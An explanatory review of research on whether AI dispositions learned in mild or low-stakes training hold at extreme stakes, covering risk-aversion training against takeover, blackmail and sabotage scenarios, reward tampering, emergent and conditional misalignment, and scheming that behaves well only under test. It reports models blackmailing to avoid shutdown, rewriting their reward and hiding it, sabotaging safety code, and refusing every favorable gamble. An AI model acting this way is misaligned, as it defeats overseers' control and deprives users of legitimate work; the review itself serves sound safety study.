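The caution may extend to enormous stakes partly because the worked answers used in training reason explicitly about CARA utility before naming an option. The model may have learned from them a written procedure that works for any number. The arithmetic becomes easier with huge prizes, because e^(−0.01*x*) is practically zero for any *x* above about $1,000. If the model did learn such a procedure, the training should help most when a choice comes with stated sums and probabilities, which a real opportunity to seize power would not have.

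### Does the caution weaken as the stakes rise?

Dhoot and colleagues repeated three of these methods on four newer models and tested each on 200 questions per tier. The table shows the percentage of safe choices at medium, high and astronomical stakes.

| | Qwen3.5-9B | Gemma-4-12B | Qwen3.8-27B | Gemma-4-31B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 45 / 48 / 41 | 18 / 7 / 4 | 30 / 21 / 6 | 25 / 14 / 3 |
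| Supervised fine-tuning | 71 / 67 / 69 | 65 / 68 / 63 | 25 / 21 / 12 | 59 / 50 / 34 |
| Tie training | 54 / 55 / 46 | 62 / 59 / 58 | 20 / 17 / 12 | 90 / 89 / 87 |
| Preference optimization | 50 / 51 / 41 | 18 / 8 / 7 | 45 / 47 / 39 | 21 / 15 / 4 |

In all twelve trained models, the rate is lower at astronomical stakes than at medium stakes, by between 2 and about 26 points. Many of these drops are small enough to be due to chance, and every model answered the same questions, so their agreement is weaker evidence than twelve separate experiments would provide.

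The untrained models also made fewer safe choices as the stakes rose, so the effect of training did not necessarily shrink. On Gemma-4-12B, supervised fine-tuning raised the rate of safe choices by 47 percentage points at medium stakes and 59 at astronomical stakes. Where training worked at all, models kept most of the caution they showed at $1 million when the stakes rose by 94 powers of ten. The main exception is supervised fine-tuning on Gemma-4-31B, where the rate of safe choices fell by almost half.

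The survival of risk aversion at enormous stakes is less surprising than it sounds, because an ideal agent with constant absolute risk aversion (CARA) would treat $1 million and 10^100 dollars alike. A model that has learned to take the likelier gain can pass tests at both stakes without judging how much larger one prize is than the other.

Results depended more on the model than on the stakes. Tie training produced 87 percent safe choices on one model and 12 percent on another, and preference optimization had almost no effect on the two Gemma models. The results on Qwen3.8-27B may be weak because the Qwen training answers put their calculations in a separate "thinking" step, which Dhoot and colleagues switched off during testing. On Qwen3.5-9B, more than 5 percent of answers were unreadable after supervised fine-tuning, and the rates exclude them.

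### Teaching a character instead of answers

Dhoot and colleagues also tried to give models a cautious character without showing them any of the benchmark's gambles. They wrote twelve "constitutions", each a list of 8 to 13 first-person statements. One begins "I am risk-averse, not timid". All twelve constitutions include the CARA formula with α = 0.01.

The training uses two copies of the same model, a teacher with the constitution in its prompt and a student without it. The student answers an open-ended question, such as whether to leave a secure job for a less secure one with a 20 percent raise. The teacher then calculates the probability it would give each word of that answer. Training adjusts the student's weights to favor words the teacher gives a higher probability, until the student answers as if it had the constitution too. None of the 960 questions was a menu of gambles.

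This tests whether a described disposition carries over to a new kind of task. It only partly tests extrapolation to larger stakes, because the stakes in the training questions ranged from trivial to enormous, including a research budget of $1 billion. Some constitutions also included a worked example of a $100,000 gamble.

The next table shows the average percentage of safe choices across the three tiers. For each model, it uses whichever of the twelve constitutions did best, which makes the method look somewhat better than it is.

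| | Untrained | After character training | Untrained, with the constitution in its prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 44 | 54 | 85 |
| Gemma-4-12B | 10 | 86 | 87 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 19 | 39 | 86 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 14 | 91 | 88 |

All four models could act out the character when given the constitution, but only the Gemma models learned it well. As the stakes rose, the best Gemma students became more cautious, going from 85 to 87 percent on the smaller model and from 86 to 97 percent on the larger. The best Qwen students became less cautious, falling from 57 to 44 percent and from 46 to 31 percent.

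On all four models, constitutions that described what the model is like worked better than ones that told it what to do in a given situation. Adding worked examples of gambles usually didn't help and often hurt. The amount of training mattered most. The Gemma models hardly changed while training on the first 2 million tokens (words or pieces of words) of their own answers, then improved sharply, so a developer who stopped early would have concluded that the method failed.

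### When the menu disappears

A model could do well on the benchmark just by learning to answer one kind of menu. To check for this, Dhoot and colleagues changed the format in four ways. They placed the decision inside a larger task, had the model act by sending a command to software, described probabilities only in words, and asked the model to divide a budget between a gamble and a safe alternative. The table gives the average percentage of correctly cautious choices across these formats.

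| | Character training | Supervised fine-tuning | Tie training | Preference optimization |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 90 | 55 | 57 | 52 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 95 | 46 | 50 | 49 |
| Gemma-4-12B | 77 | 85 | 83 | 46 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 75 | 63 | 83 | 51 |

On the Qwen models, character training did far better than any method that used the benchmark's own gambles. But on Gemma, tie training beat character training on both models, and supervised fine-tuning beat it on the smaller one.

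After supervised fine-tuning, both Qwen models had learned to be cautious when choosing from menus of lettered options, but this caution did not extend to the budget task, where they had to choose a percentage. They typically replied in about nine tokens and put the whole budget into the gamble.

Oddly, the Qwen3.8-27B student scored 95 percent here but only 39 percent on the menus. The instructions may explain the gap, if the student's caution depends on being able to reason at length. Only the menu test included instructions to think briefly, leave out calculations and return only a label. Under the constitution, the model should write out the calculation before choosing, and in the budget task this student typically wrote about 2,450 tokens.

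These averages also come mostly from questions about ordinary sums. In three of the formats, only about a quarter of the questions had astronomical stakes, and the budget task had none.

### Too much caution

Gemma-4-31B's best student chose the safe option 97 percent of the time at astronomical stakes, the highest rate of any trained model. In the budget task, however, it never put anything into the gamble, and its answers were usually two tokens long. It also refused every favorable gamble Dhoot and colleagues offered it that a CARA agent with α = 0.01 would accept, while the untrained model with the same constitution in its prompt accepted them all. The student had therefore learned something cruder than what its teacher demonstrated.

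A model that refuses every gamble could still be unsafe, even though it would look excellent on the astronomical tier. Forethought compares a 51 percent chance of earning $394 by cooperating with a 99 percent chance of getting $10 by stealing. An agent with risk aversion α = 0.01 cooperates. A more risk-averse agent, with α = 0.1, steals, because the theft has an expected utility of 0.99 × (1 − e^(−1)) = 0.63 and the wage has at most 0.51.

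Worked answers taught the right degree of caution better than character training did. On benchmark questions that an overly cautious agent would get wrong, both Gemma models scored 96 to 99 percent after supervised fine-tuning or tie training. The best character-trained students scored 76 and 62 percent, below the untrained models' 79 and 82 percent. Prizes in one of these questions go up to $2,430, so models can apply a learned degree of caution at least somewhat beyond $100.

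### Whose resources, and how soon?

Zhang and colleagues found that caution about money partly transferred to gambles over computing time (measured in GPU-hours), lives saved, and money belonging to a user. In the later replication, tie training raised Gemma-4-12B's rate of CARA choices from 19 to 83 percent for computing time, from 16 to 51 percent for lives, and from 23 to 78 percent for a user's money. It did not raise this rate for Qwen3.8-27B in any of the three.

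More transfer is not always better. An agent with α = 0.01 per life would prefer a 51 percent chance of saving 394 people to a 50 percent chance of saving everyone on Earth. An assistant that manages a user's money should also follow the user's attitude to risk rather than its own.

The constitutions make this second point explicitly, and Gemma-4-31B's best student seems to have learned it. It made the CARA choice 81 percent of the time for its own computing time but only 26 percent of the time for a user's money, close to the untrained model's 21 percent. After tie training, the same model made the CARA choice with a user's money 81 percent of the time. The benchmark's scoring favors tie training here, although a user would probably prefer the character-trained model. The smaller Gemma student distinguished less clearly between the two cases, making the CARA choice 75 percent of the time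 for its own computing time and 57 percent for a user's money.

Character training also made models more likely to prefer a smaller reward now to a larger one later. Averaged over the twelve constitutions, this preference rose from 55 to 68 percent on Qwen3.5-9B, from 33 to 72 percent on Qwen3.8-27B, from 25 to 43 percent on Gemma-4-12B, and from 7 to 26 percent on Gemma-4-31B.

Dhoot and colleagues also trained models on a risk-neutral character and on an unrelated one, the keeper of a small mineral museum, to test whether any character training would increase the preference for early rewards. On the Gemma models, training on the risk-neutral character reduced this preference, so the increase from risk-averse training seems to come from risk aversion itself. On Qwen3.8-27B, training on the museum keeper raised the preference to 53 percent, which suggests that the training procedure caused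 part of the increase in that model.

A short time horizon could make a long plan to seize power less attractive to an AI. But it would also make promised future wages worth less to the AI, so developers would have to pay more to keep it cooperative.

### How far this is from a safeguard

Zhang and colleagues regard their results as encouraging but not consistent enough for a reliable failsafe. With a safe-choice rate of 70 percent, a model that faced ten independent choices would choose safely in all ten less than 3 percent of the time. Even at 97 percent, it would choose safely in all of a hundred choices only about one time in twenty. Real choices might not be independent, since a model could fail consistently on certain wordings and never on others, but a safeguard against takeover must rarely fail in either case.

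No model won or lost anything in these experiments. In Holt and Laury's study, people became more cautious when large payoffs were real, but their choices over imaginary money gave almost no indication of how much. A language model might likewise describe what a cautious agent would do without being disposed to do it, or behave differently because it recognizes a test. Forethought suggests paying AIs the winnings from their training gambles, which would address part of this problem, but neither team paid its models.

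The prompts also state every probability, whereas an AI considering a real takeover would have to estimate its own chance of success. If it overestimated that chance, a risk-averse AI could rebel while following its utility function perfectly. Training on gambles with known odds does not correct this overconfidence.

The models were small, with 1.7 to 31 billion parameters, and the results did not improve steadily with size. Supervised fine-tuning worked much better on the 9-billion-parameter Qwen model than on the 27-billion-parameter one. Thornley also co-wrote both experimental papers, so the proposal still lacks an independent test.

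## Does good or bad conduct learned in mild cases reach severe ones?

Researchers who study honesty or restraint in AI systems have to judge how severe each case is, and at best they can rank the cases. They can say that blackmail is worse than flattery, but not how many times worse. They therefore can't plot conduct against severity, as they could against dollar amounts, and check whether the line stays straight or levels off. They can train a model on milder cases, test it on more severe ones, and compare how often it misbehaves with and without the training.

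A clean version of this experiment would change only the severity. Most existing experiments also change the topic, or move from conversation to tasks in which the model acts through software. The harm is usually fictional too. For example, the engineer a model threatens doesn't exist. None of these tests is a dangerous input in Carlsmith's sense, because the model has no real chance of going rogue.

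### From giving advice to resisting temptation

In 2025 Anthropic reported that models from across the industry sometimes blackmailed an engineer in a fictional scenario to avoid being shut down. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes how the company tried to train this behavior out of its Claude models. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved 22 percent of the time, averaged over three staged scenarios that tempted it to blackmail someone, sabotage research, or frame someone for a crime.

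They first trained the model on about 10,000 examples in which an assistant turned down a very similar temptation. This helped surprisingly little. They then generated new examples while instructing the assistant to think about its role and values, and deleted the instruction before training. In the new examples, the assistant acted as well as before, but it tended to explain its actions in ethical terms instead of just ignoring the temptation.

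| Training data | Amount (tokens) | Rate of misconduct |
|---|---|---|
| None | | 22 percent |
| Assistant resists similar temptations | 30 million | 15 percent |
| The same, with ethical reasoning | about 30 million | about 3 percent |
| The same, with more examples | about 85 million | about 1 percent |
| Assistant advises a user who faces a dilemma | 3 million | about 1 percent |
| The same advice, without a final revision | | 19 percent |

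Only the last two rows involve an increase in severity. In these examples, the user could reach a reasonable goal by breaking a norm or evading oversight, and the assistant only gives advice. Kutasov and colleagues describe the problems as moderately high in stakes, and one example is a copyright dispute over AI-generated content. This training worked as well as the best training on the temptations themselves while using one twenty-eighth of the data. The resulting model also did better on a broader automated check for misconduct.

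In the final revision, Claude reread each piece of advice alongside the relevant part of its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should act and why, and rewrote the advice to fit. Without this step, training on the same kind of dilemma barely improved the model's conduct.

Kutasov and colleagues conclude that training on reasons generalizes further than training on examples of good actions. The second and third rows support this best, because the actions in both are good and the results were similar when all the datasets had the same number of examples. But the comparison doesn't completely isolate the effect of reasons. Under the most effective instruction, the assistant also had to be transparent, oppose deception, and leave final decisions to humans, so the new examples differed in attitude as well as explanation.

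Training directly on severe cases can make a model look better behaved than it is. Anthropic trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on staged temptations, and its blackmail rate was near zero. But in situations far from that training, it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had no such training.

### Severity or format?

Claude 4 resorted to blackmail in a test even though it had been through safety training. Kutasov and colleagues attribute this to a difference in setting, rather than to good conduct failing to reach severe situations. Nearly all of the safety training consisted of conversations, whereas in the test the model could read and send emails by itself.

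They suggest that where a model has had little safety training, it goes back to what it learned in pretraining, the first stage of training, which uses a huge body of text. That text includes a lot of science fiction about AIs that turn on people. This would be a form of reversion in which the model defaults to a character rather than a constant answer. One piece of evidence is that Sonnet 4 committed sabotage more often when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude.

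Kutasov and colleagues also added descriptions of software tools and more varied background instructions to ordinary safety conversations. The tools were useless for the task and the users' requests stayed the same, but the model improved somewhat faster on the staged temptations. So part of the apparent failure at high severity may come from the unfamiliar format. Testing the model on a mild temptation in the same email-reading format would help separate the effect of severity from the effect of format.

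### Good conduct in one subject

In reinforcement learning, a model tries out answers, a grader scores them, and the model becomes more likely to give answers like the high-scoring ones. In *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues at OpenAI replaced 5 percent of the usual reinforcement learning material with invented conversations in which the model is rewarded for fifteen traits, such as truthfulness, fairness and openness to correction. In one, the model has to withdraw a claim about turmeric and Crohn's disease that it can't verify. In another, it has to talk an engineer out of updating a whole fleet of warehouse robots just to make their lights brighter.

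The resulting model beat one with the same amount of ordinary training on 44 of 53 independent tests and was significantly worse on three. Its average score over all 53 was 9.1 percentage points higher. When the special conversations were all about health, the model still did better on 17 of 19 tests unrelated to health. For example, its score for not cheating on impossible programming tasks rose from 0.14 to 0.40.

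This is strong evidence that good conduct spreads across subjects, but not that it spreads from mild cases to severe ones. Some of the training conversations are about medication withdrawal, which can be life-threatening and is arguably more serious than cheating on a programming test.

In a control experiment, Jagadeesh and colleagues kept the conversations but rewarded general helpfulness instead of the fifteen traits. They found no significant improvement on any of the ten tests they compared, which is consistent with what happened when Kutasov and colleagues left out the final revision. Training on difficult situations is apparently not enough if the training doesn't favor handling them well.

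The trained model also refused more often, in 2.7 percent of everyday conversations compared with 1.5 percent for the other model. Refusals don't explain most of the gains, because the trained model still did better on 19 of 20 tests when the researchers counted only questions that both models answered.

Sixteen of the 53 tests used material from real conversations with users. The model improved on 14 of them, but the average gain was only 3.6 points. On the other 37 tests, the average gain works out to about 11.5 points. The smaller gain may be closer to what users would notice, but it could also be smaller because those 16 tests left less room for improvement.

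Before this experiment, Jagadeesh and colleagues compared many OpenAI models on a large set of existing alignment tests. The average rank correlation between two tests was only 0.107. That is more than chance would produce, so they infer that the tests partly measure shared tendencies. But a model's rank on one test still predicts little about its rank on another, which suggests that severe misconduct will be hard to predict from a mild test.

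### Stories about well-behaved machines

If science fiction gives models a bad default, training them on stories about well-behaved AIs might give them a better one. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch, using synthetic documents about AIs behaving well in high-stakes situations for about 1 percent of the text. They then asked thousands of questions that each offered a good and a bad action. Adding the documents reduced the share of bad choices from 45 to 9 percent on questions that matched them and from 40 to 6 percent on questions that didn't. After the usual fine-tuning for helpfulness and safety, models trained without the documents still chose the bad action on 34 percent of the matching questions, compared with 9 percent for models trained with them.

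The documents already described deception and the pursuit of power, so the questions were no more severe than the training. It was still unclear whether the effect would persist when the format changed. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* tests this on a model about the size of o4-mini, an earlier reasoning model. One copy was trained on 230,000 documents about well-behaved AIs, another on as many about badly behaved AIs, and a third on neither. All three were then trained further on mathematics, programming and similar tasks, without any safety training.

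On questions like those of Tice and colleagues, the copies ranked in the expected order, though their scores were closer together. On most of the conversational tests, the copy trained on text about good AIs did no better than the one trained on text about bad AIs. On tests in which the models acted autonomously, all three had about the same average score.

Two of the conversational tests were exceptions. The copy that had read about good AIs did better on the blackmail test, and the copy that had read about bad AIs did better on a test of concern for people's well-being. Blackmail is one of the most serious acts tested, so the effect did not simply weaken as severity increased.

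Kutasov and colleagues had more success with documents about Claude's constitution and roughly 12,000 fictional stories. Many of the stories were about ordinary but difficult conversations with users, and none was specifically about blackmail. The blackmail rate fell from 65 to 19 percent, so the improvement extended to a more severe situation than those conversations. In related experiments, the benefit of the constitution documents survived later reinforcement learning.

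Several differences could explain why the two companies got such different results. Anthropic's documents described one particular character and its reasons, while OpenAI's described many AIs making choices in invented scenarios. Anthropic also followed the documents with some safety training, which OpenAI deliberately left out. A good default may need later training to build on it.

A model can also learn a description of a disposition without acquiring the disposition. After learning the constitution, Anthropic's models gave different answers when researchers asked what Claude believes and what "you" believe, and the gap persisted in Claude Opus 4.5. But models whose answers to open-ended questions about their values were closer to the constitution also tended to blackmail less, so they had learned more than how to recite it.

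### From flattery to tampering

For bad conduct, the clearest experiment on rising severity is in *Sycophancy to Subterfuge* (Denison et al., 2024), which describes a series of tasks that a model could cheat on in increasingly serious ways. In the mildest, it could earn reward by flattering a user's political views. In a more serious one, it could alter a checklist to hide unfinished work. In the most serious, which was not part of the training, it could rewrite the code that calculated its own reward.

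After training on the milder tasks, the model rewrote its reward in 45 of 32,768 trials, and in 7 of those it also tried to hide the change. A model without this training never rewrote its reward in 100,000 trials. Mild misconduct can therefore lead to severe misconduct, but here it did so only about once in 730 trials. A tester who ran 100 trials would have an 87 percent chance of seeing no tampering. Training the model to stop cheating on the milder tasks made tampering rarer but did not eliminate it.

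A year later, Betley and colleagues found a much more visible effect, which they named emergent misalignment. They fine-tuned GPT-4o to write code with security holes without mentioning them. When asked unrelated questions, the model then praised Nazis, told lies and gave dangerous medical advice.

The shocking answers aren't obviously more severe than the insecure code, since a hidden security hole can do real damage and most of the answers were only words. The usual headline figure of 20 percent is also on the high side. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, point out that it comes from eight questions that Betley and colleagues chose afterwards for their interesting results, and that the rate was 6 percent on 48 questions fixed in advance.

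Schreiber and Goldstein reproduced the effect in GPT-4o, then gave twelve openly available models the same kind of training. Only two became broadly misaligned in both training runs. They also found that the wider misconduct appears late. In one run, DeepSeek-V3.1 had learned 93 percent of the coding task by step 8 of 40, before its answers to other questions became measurably worse. Stopping early prevented the spread in most cases, with little loss of performance on the task.

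A model can learn a narrow bad habit without becoming bad in general. But the two susceptible models each had more than 200 billion weights, and the effect tended to grow with model size (correlation 0.67), so reassuring results from small models may not hold for larger ones.

MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025) studied cheating on programming tasks, a habit that models can pick up without any deliberate bad examples. Their model first read about ways to cheat, then was trained with reinforcement learning on tasks where cheating was rewarded. At about the time it learned to cheat, it also began to misbehave in other ways. In one test, it tried to sabotage code for safety research about 12 percent of the time. The model's misconduct had spread from a fairly minor offense to a serious one. Because both involve programming, the experiment comes closer than most to changing severity alone.

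### Cures that work only in some contexts

To correct misconduct learned from bad examples, developers can mix in good examples or train on good examples afterwards. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) shows that these methods can leave the misconduct in place but make it depend on certain cues. GPT-4o fine-tuned on a mixture of 20 percent insecure code and 80 percent ordinary helpful conversation gave bad answers to less than 0.4 percent of the standard questions. The rate rose to 22.3 percent when the model was asked to write its answers as Python code.

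The cue can be just a topic. Another model was trained on harmless recipes mixed with fish recipes that contained poison. It gave no bad answers to a person bored on a road trip, but 8.7 percent of its answers to a person bored on a fishing trip were bad.

Training on good examples after the bad ones worked much better than mixing the two. A model trained first on only insecure code and then on 10,000 good conversations gave bad answers 0.41 percent of the time with the coding cue, and almost never without it.

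A third cure, inoculation prompting, adds an instruction to the bad training examples that makes the behavior acceptable, so that the model can fit them without learning a bad character. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on wrong answers to trivia questions, with an instruction to answer wrongly. When a later test included the same instruction, 21.6 percent of the model's answers to unrelated questions were misaligned. The rate was 11.6 percent when GPT-4.1 itself had written the wrong answers used in training. In other experiments, even an instruction with the opposite meaning could bring the misconduct back.

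These models resemble the people who kept separate rules for forest fires and back burns. MacDiarmid and colleagues had found a similar split. After safety training on conversations, their model behaved well in conversation but still misbehaved when it used software to carry out tasks.

Removing bad examples before training does not always prevent bad conduct either. *Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail?* (Engels and Nanda, 2026) lists seven possible reasons. The first is that filters miss very mild examples of a trait, which then lead to more obvious forms of it. For blackmail, however, the evidence points mostly to the teacher, the model that wrote the training answers. Having a different teacher answer a small set of questions removed the blackmail, but dropping those questions from training did not. A model may therefore learn severe misconduct even if nobody can find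 a mild form of it in the training data.

### Do good and bad conduct spread equally far?

The experiments differ in what they changed between training and testing, and only some of them bear directly on severity.

| Study | Training | Test | Main change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Denison and colleagues | Flattery and altered checklists | Rewriting its own reward | Severity |
| MacDiarmid and colleagues | Cheating on programming tasks | Sabotage of safety research | Severity |
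| Kutasov and colleagues | Advice, or documents and stories | Blackmail and similar acts | Severity and format |
| Betley and colleagues | Hidden security holes | Unrelated questions | Topic, perhaps severity |
| Jagadeesh and colleagues | Good conduct in realistic conversations | 53 independent tests | Topic and format |
| Tice and colleagues | Documents about AIs at high stakes | Questions about similar situations | Format |
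| OpenAI | The same kind of documents | Conversations and independent action | Format |
| Dubiński and colleagues | Bad examples with a cure | Questions with and without a cue | Context |

Many other encouraging results also involve changes in format or scale. For example, Anthropic had AI agents search for ways to reduce ten alignment failures. The best method for reducing deception still worked in longer test conversations and on a model 4.5 times larger, but neither change made the situations more severe.

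In the first three rows, training on milder misconduct raised severe misconduct from about zero to 0.14 percent in one case and 12 percent in another, while training on milder good conduct lowered it from 22 to 1 percent and from 65 to 19 percent. These figures can't show that good conduct spreads further than bad conduct, because the models, amounts of training and starting rates all differ, and a model that hardly ever misbehaves has little room to improve.

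Tice and colleagues made a fairer comparison by giving the same model equal amounts of good and bad material, although their documents were already about severe cases. The good documents lowered the rate of bad choices by 36 percentage points on matching questions and 34 on other questions. The bad documents raised it by 6 points on matching questions and had no effect on other questions. In this one setting, good conduct spread much further. In OpenAI's experiment, neither kind of document had much effect in cases very different from those in the documents.

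Good training may also limit how far later bad training spreads. After Jagadeesh and colleagues fine-tuned models to give bad medical advice, a model without reinforcement learning scored 0.36 lower on a general test of misconduct, while the model they had trained on good conduct scored only 0.08 lower. Both became much worse at medical questions. The researchers acknowledge that ordinary reinforcement learning might have given the same protection, because the comparison model had none.

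Good results in published tests have not settled the question, even at the company that reported some of the best. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, writes that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behavior only in narrow contexts. This is a general judgment, with no rates to compare with those of Kutasov and colleagues, but Lindsey also had evidence from outside staged tests. Claude and other AI systems had carried out cyberattacks on real people and systems, and had tried to cover up actions their developers did not allow.

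## How can one forecast whether a disposition will hold beyond its training range?

Suppose a model chooses the safe option 2 percent of the time, whatever the stakes. After fine-tuning, it does so 98 percent of the time when $10 is at stake and 95 percent when $1,000 is. Its developers want to know what it would do with a trillion dollars at stake, but they can't risk that much money in a test.

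Extending the trend in a straight line requires a score with no upper or lower limit. The usual choice is the log-odds, the input to the logistic function, which is the natural logarithm of the ratio of safe to unsafe choices. At $10 the ratio is 49 to 1 and the log-odds are 3.89. At $1,000 the ratio is 19 to 1 and the log-odds are 2.94. If the log-odds fall by the same amount with each tenfold increase in the stakes, they lose 0.47 per step. Nine more steps, to $1 trillion, bring them to −1.32, which is a 21 percent chance of a safe choice. If they instead fall by the same amount with each extra dollar, the model chooses unsafely half the time at about $4,100.

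| Pattern beyond $1,000 | $10,000 | $1 million | $1 trillion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line against powers of ten | 92% | 82% | 21% |
| Straight line against dollars | 0.3% | almost 0% | almost 0% |
| Saturation | 95% | 95% | 95% |
| Reversion to untrained behavior | 2% to 95% | 2% to 95% | 2% |

All four rows fit both measurements. The line against dollars is the least plausible, given the evidence that language models represent numbers on a roughly logarithmic scale, and a handful of choices at $10,000 would rule it out. Distinguishing the other line from saturation would take roughly 500 choices at $10,000, where their predictions differ by 3 points, but only about 30 at $1 million, where they differ by 13. Testing at higher stakes is therefore much more informative than repeating the same test.

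Even if the developers knew that the line against powers of ten was right, their forecast for a trillion dollars would be very imprecise. With 1,000 choices at each of the two original stakes, sampling error in the slope gives the forecast a 95 percent range of about 2 to 77 percent.

For gambles with stated odds, the risk-aversion experiments support predicting saturation, because most of the models that learned caution kept most of it across 94 powers of ten. There is no comparable evidence for honesty or obedience.

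### What does a fine-tuned model fall back on?

The last row of the table assumes that the model returns to its behavior before fine-tuning. If it instead returned to the average of its fine-tuning examples, and those were split evenly between the two stakes, it would choose safely about 96 percent of the time, and reversion would be harmless. So what the model reverts to matters as much as whether it reverts.

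In the most direct experiment, Kang and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 2 on multiple-choice questions. The correct answers were spread evenly from A to D for questions the model had the knowledge to answer, but the target was always B or C for unfamiliar ones. As new questions became less familiar, the model's predictions moved towards an even split between B and C. Neither the overall distribution of training answers nor the model's behavior on more familiar questions would have predicted this.

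But "unfamiliar" there referred to questions about facts the model had not learned in pretraining. Kang and colleagues did not study questions that are unlike the fine-tuning data, which they treat as a separate case. A decision about a trillion dollars probably falls under that separate case, since pretraining text contains plenty about vast fortunes and seizures of power, while everyday fine-tuning examples contain little.

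For that kind of case, the earlier behavior is a more natural candidate. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) summarizes one reason, the persona selection model. On this view, a language model learns to imitate many characters in pretraining, and later training brings out and refines one of them, the Assistant, so an extreme situation might bring out a different character.

Later training can also change the default. *The Persona Hierarchy Model* (2026) proposes that a model has a default character that influences its behavior in every context, and local characters tied to particular contexts. Under this hypothesis, the effects of fine-tuning spread widely if the training context brings out a character close to the default, and otherwise stay local. In one experiment, a prompt about safety only partly restored a fine-tuned model's earlier behavior, lowering its acceptance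 rate to 26.2 percent, compared with 0 percent before fine-tuning.

*When Safety Becomes An Outlier* (2026) argues that harmless later fine-tuning easily overrides stock refusals because they are weakly connected to the rest of what a model has learned. Models trained on explanations of why a request is harmful kept their safe behavior better. But this concerns further training, and a cautious phrase that survives it might still fail to appear at extreme stakes.

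Developers could test whether fine-tuning or earlier training determines how a model responds to very strange prompts by giving the same fine-tuning to two models that behaved differently beforehand. If the two then give similar answers to such prompts, the fine-tuning data determined their behavior. If each drifts back towards its own old behavior, the earlier training did.

### What else changes as the stakes rise?

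The curves above assume that only the sum of money changes, but a model can also respond to how serious the situation is. In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) looked for signs of this inside the 70-billion-parameter model Llama 3.3. They trained probes, simple classifiers that read a model's internal activity, to distinguish high-stakes messages, such as a complaint about dangerous negligence at a building site, from low-stakes ones, such as an argument about where to have dinner.

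The probes were trained on artificial messages but also worked on quite different material, including medical notes and real conversations. On the datasets used for development, the best probe scored a high-stakes text higher than a low-stakes one more than 95 percent of the time. McKenzie and colleagues had removed ambiguous cases, which made the task easier.

Since such a simple classifier can detect this signal, later layers of the model could use it too. A model might follow one policy when the signal is weak and another when it is strong. Training only on everyday cases would then teach the first policy without changing the second.

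A probe may read a signal that the model doesn't use. In *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*, Bajwa and Poesio (2026) found directions for high stakes, deception and sycophancy in a smaller Llama model, then added them to its activations. They report that changing what a model perceives and changing what it does "can disagree outright". A direction can also have its greatest effect well before the layer where a probe reads it best.

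Extreme prompts may also look like tests, because they describe situations a chatbot is unlikely to face, such as being given a trillion dollars. Suppose a model takes 90 percent of extreme prompts for tests and always chooses safely in those, but chooses safely only half the time in the rest. Its measured rate of safe choices is 0.9 × 100 + 0.1 × 50 = 95 percent, the same as in the saturation row, but its rate when it believes the stakes are real is 50 percent. This confusion could also have a benefit, because, as Forethought points out, an AI with a real chance to seize power may suspect a test and so be less confident that a rebellion would succeed.

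Higher stakes also bring new options. At $1,000, the model in the example is 19 times as likely to choose the safe option as the unsafe one. If there were ten unsafe options, each as attractive as the original, and the model weighed them independently, it would choose safely only 19 times in 29, or 66 percent of the time, even though its disposition towards each option had not changed.

The hardest case to forecast is a scheming model, which behaves well in training and tests so that it can pursue another goal later. It would behave well nearly 100 percent of the time at all stakes that developers can safely test, and less often only where it expected to succeed in pursuing that goal. Evidence against scheming must therefore come from other sources, such as the model's internal activity.

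### When a reward can outweigh a rule

The reward for breaking a rule can grow while the rule and the harm from breaking it stay the same. *Alignment by Socialization* (Brennan, Lo and Zhao, 2026) analyzed an agent that must choose between completing its task and following a rule of conduct. For example, someone may ask an assistant to share a confidential document. The urgency of the request sets the task stakes *T*, and the sensitivity of the document sets the conduct stakes *C*.

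One way to decide is to give each consideration a fixed weight. The probability that the agent completes the task is then

σ(*aT* − *bC*)

where σ is the logistic function and *a* and *b* are the weights. If *a* is above zero, this probability approaches 1 as *T* grows, whatever the value of *C*. A sufficiently urgent request gets the document even if people never approve of sharing it. In an invented environment, the weights that fit people's approval best were *a* = 2.18 and *b* = 2.98. With *C* = 2.5, that agent breaks the rule more often than not once *T* exceeds 2.98 × 2.5 / 2.18, or about 3.4. Setting *a* to zero avoids the problem, but then the agent never completes a task more than half the time, even where people nearly always want it to.

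Under an averaging rule, by contrast, the agent's probability of completing the task is a weighted average of a starting assumption and the rates at which people approved of completing it in situations the agent has already met. This probability can't exceed the highest number in the average. If the weights don't depend on *T*, raising *T* has no effect.

These policies closely match the three patterns. The fixed weights produce linear continuation, and an average with constant weights produces saturation. An agent that keeps a separate record for each situation reverts to its starting assumption in any new situation.

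Brennan and colleagues then trained small tanh networks on values of *T* and *C* up to 3 and tested them with *T* as high as 6. In the cases shown here, *C* is 2.5 and people never approved of completing the task, so every completion breaks the rule.

| Learner | Rule-breaking at *T* = 3, the edge of training | Rule-breaking at *T* = 6 |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum, with weights learned from experience | 57% | 99.9% |
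| Averaging over similar situations | under 0.4% | 12% |
| Separate record for each situation | about 0.7% | 50% |
| Network that predicts which action people reward, trained on its full history | 0.01% | 9% |
| The same, trained only on the newest example | 1.5% | 8% |
| Network that repeats its own rewarded actions, trained on its full history | 0% | 69% |
| The same, trained only on the newest example | 0% | 83% |

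The two networks in the table with perfect records inside the training range did worst outside it. A possible reason is that rewarding a network for its own actions pushes its choices towards certainty, which makes its score steep enough to swing from one extreme to the other over a short distance. Brennan and colleagues also gave one of the better networks an extra input that marked the region where people never approve. Its rule-breaking at *T* = 6 rose from 8 to 43 percent, although one might expect the marker to help.

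The results average only five training runs of tiny networks, tested at twice the trained stakes. A tanh network's output must eventually level off, but these results don't show where. Brennan and colleagues propose a similar experiment on a language model but have not yet run it.

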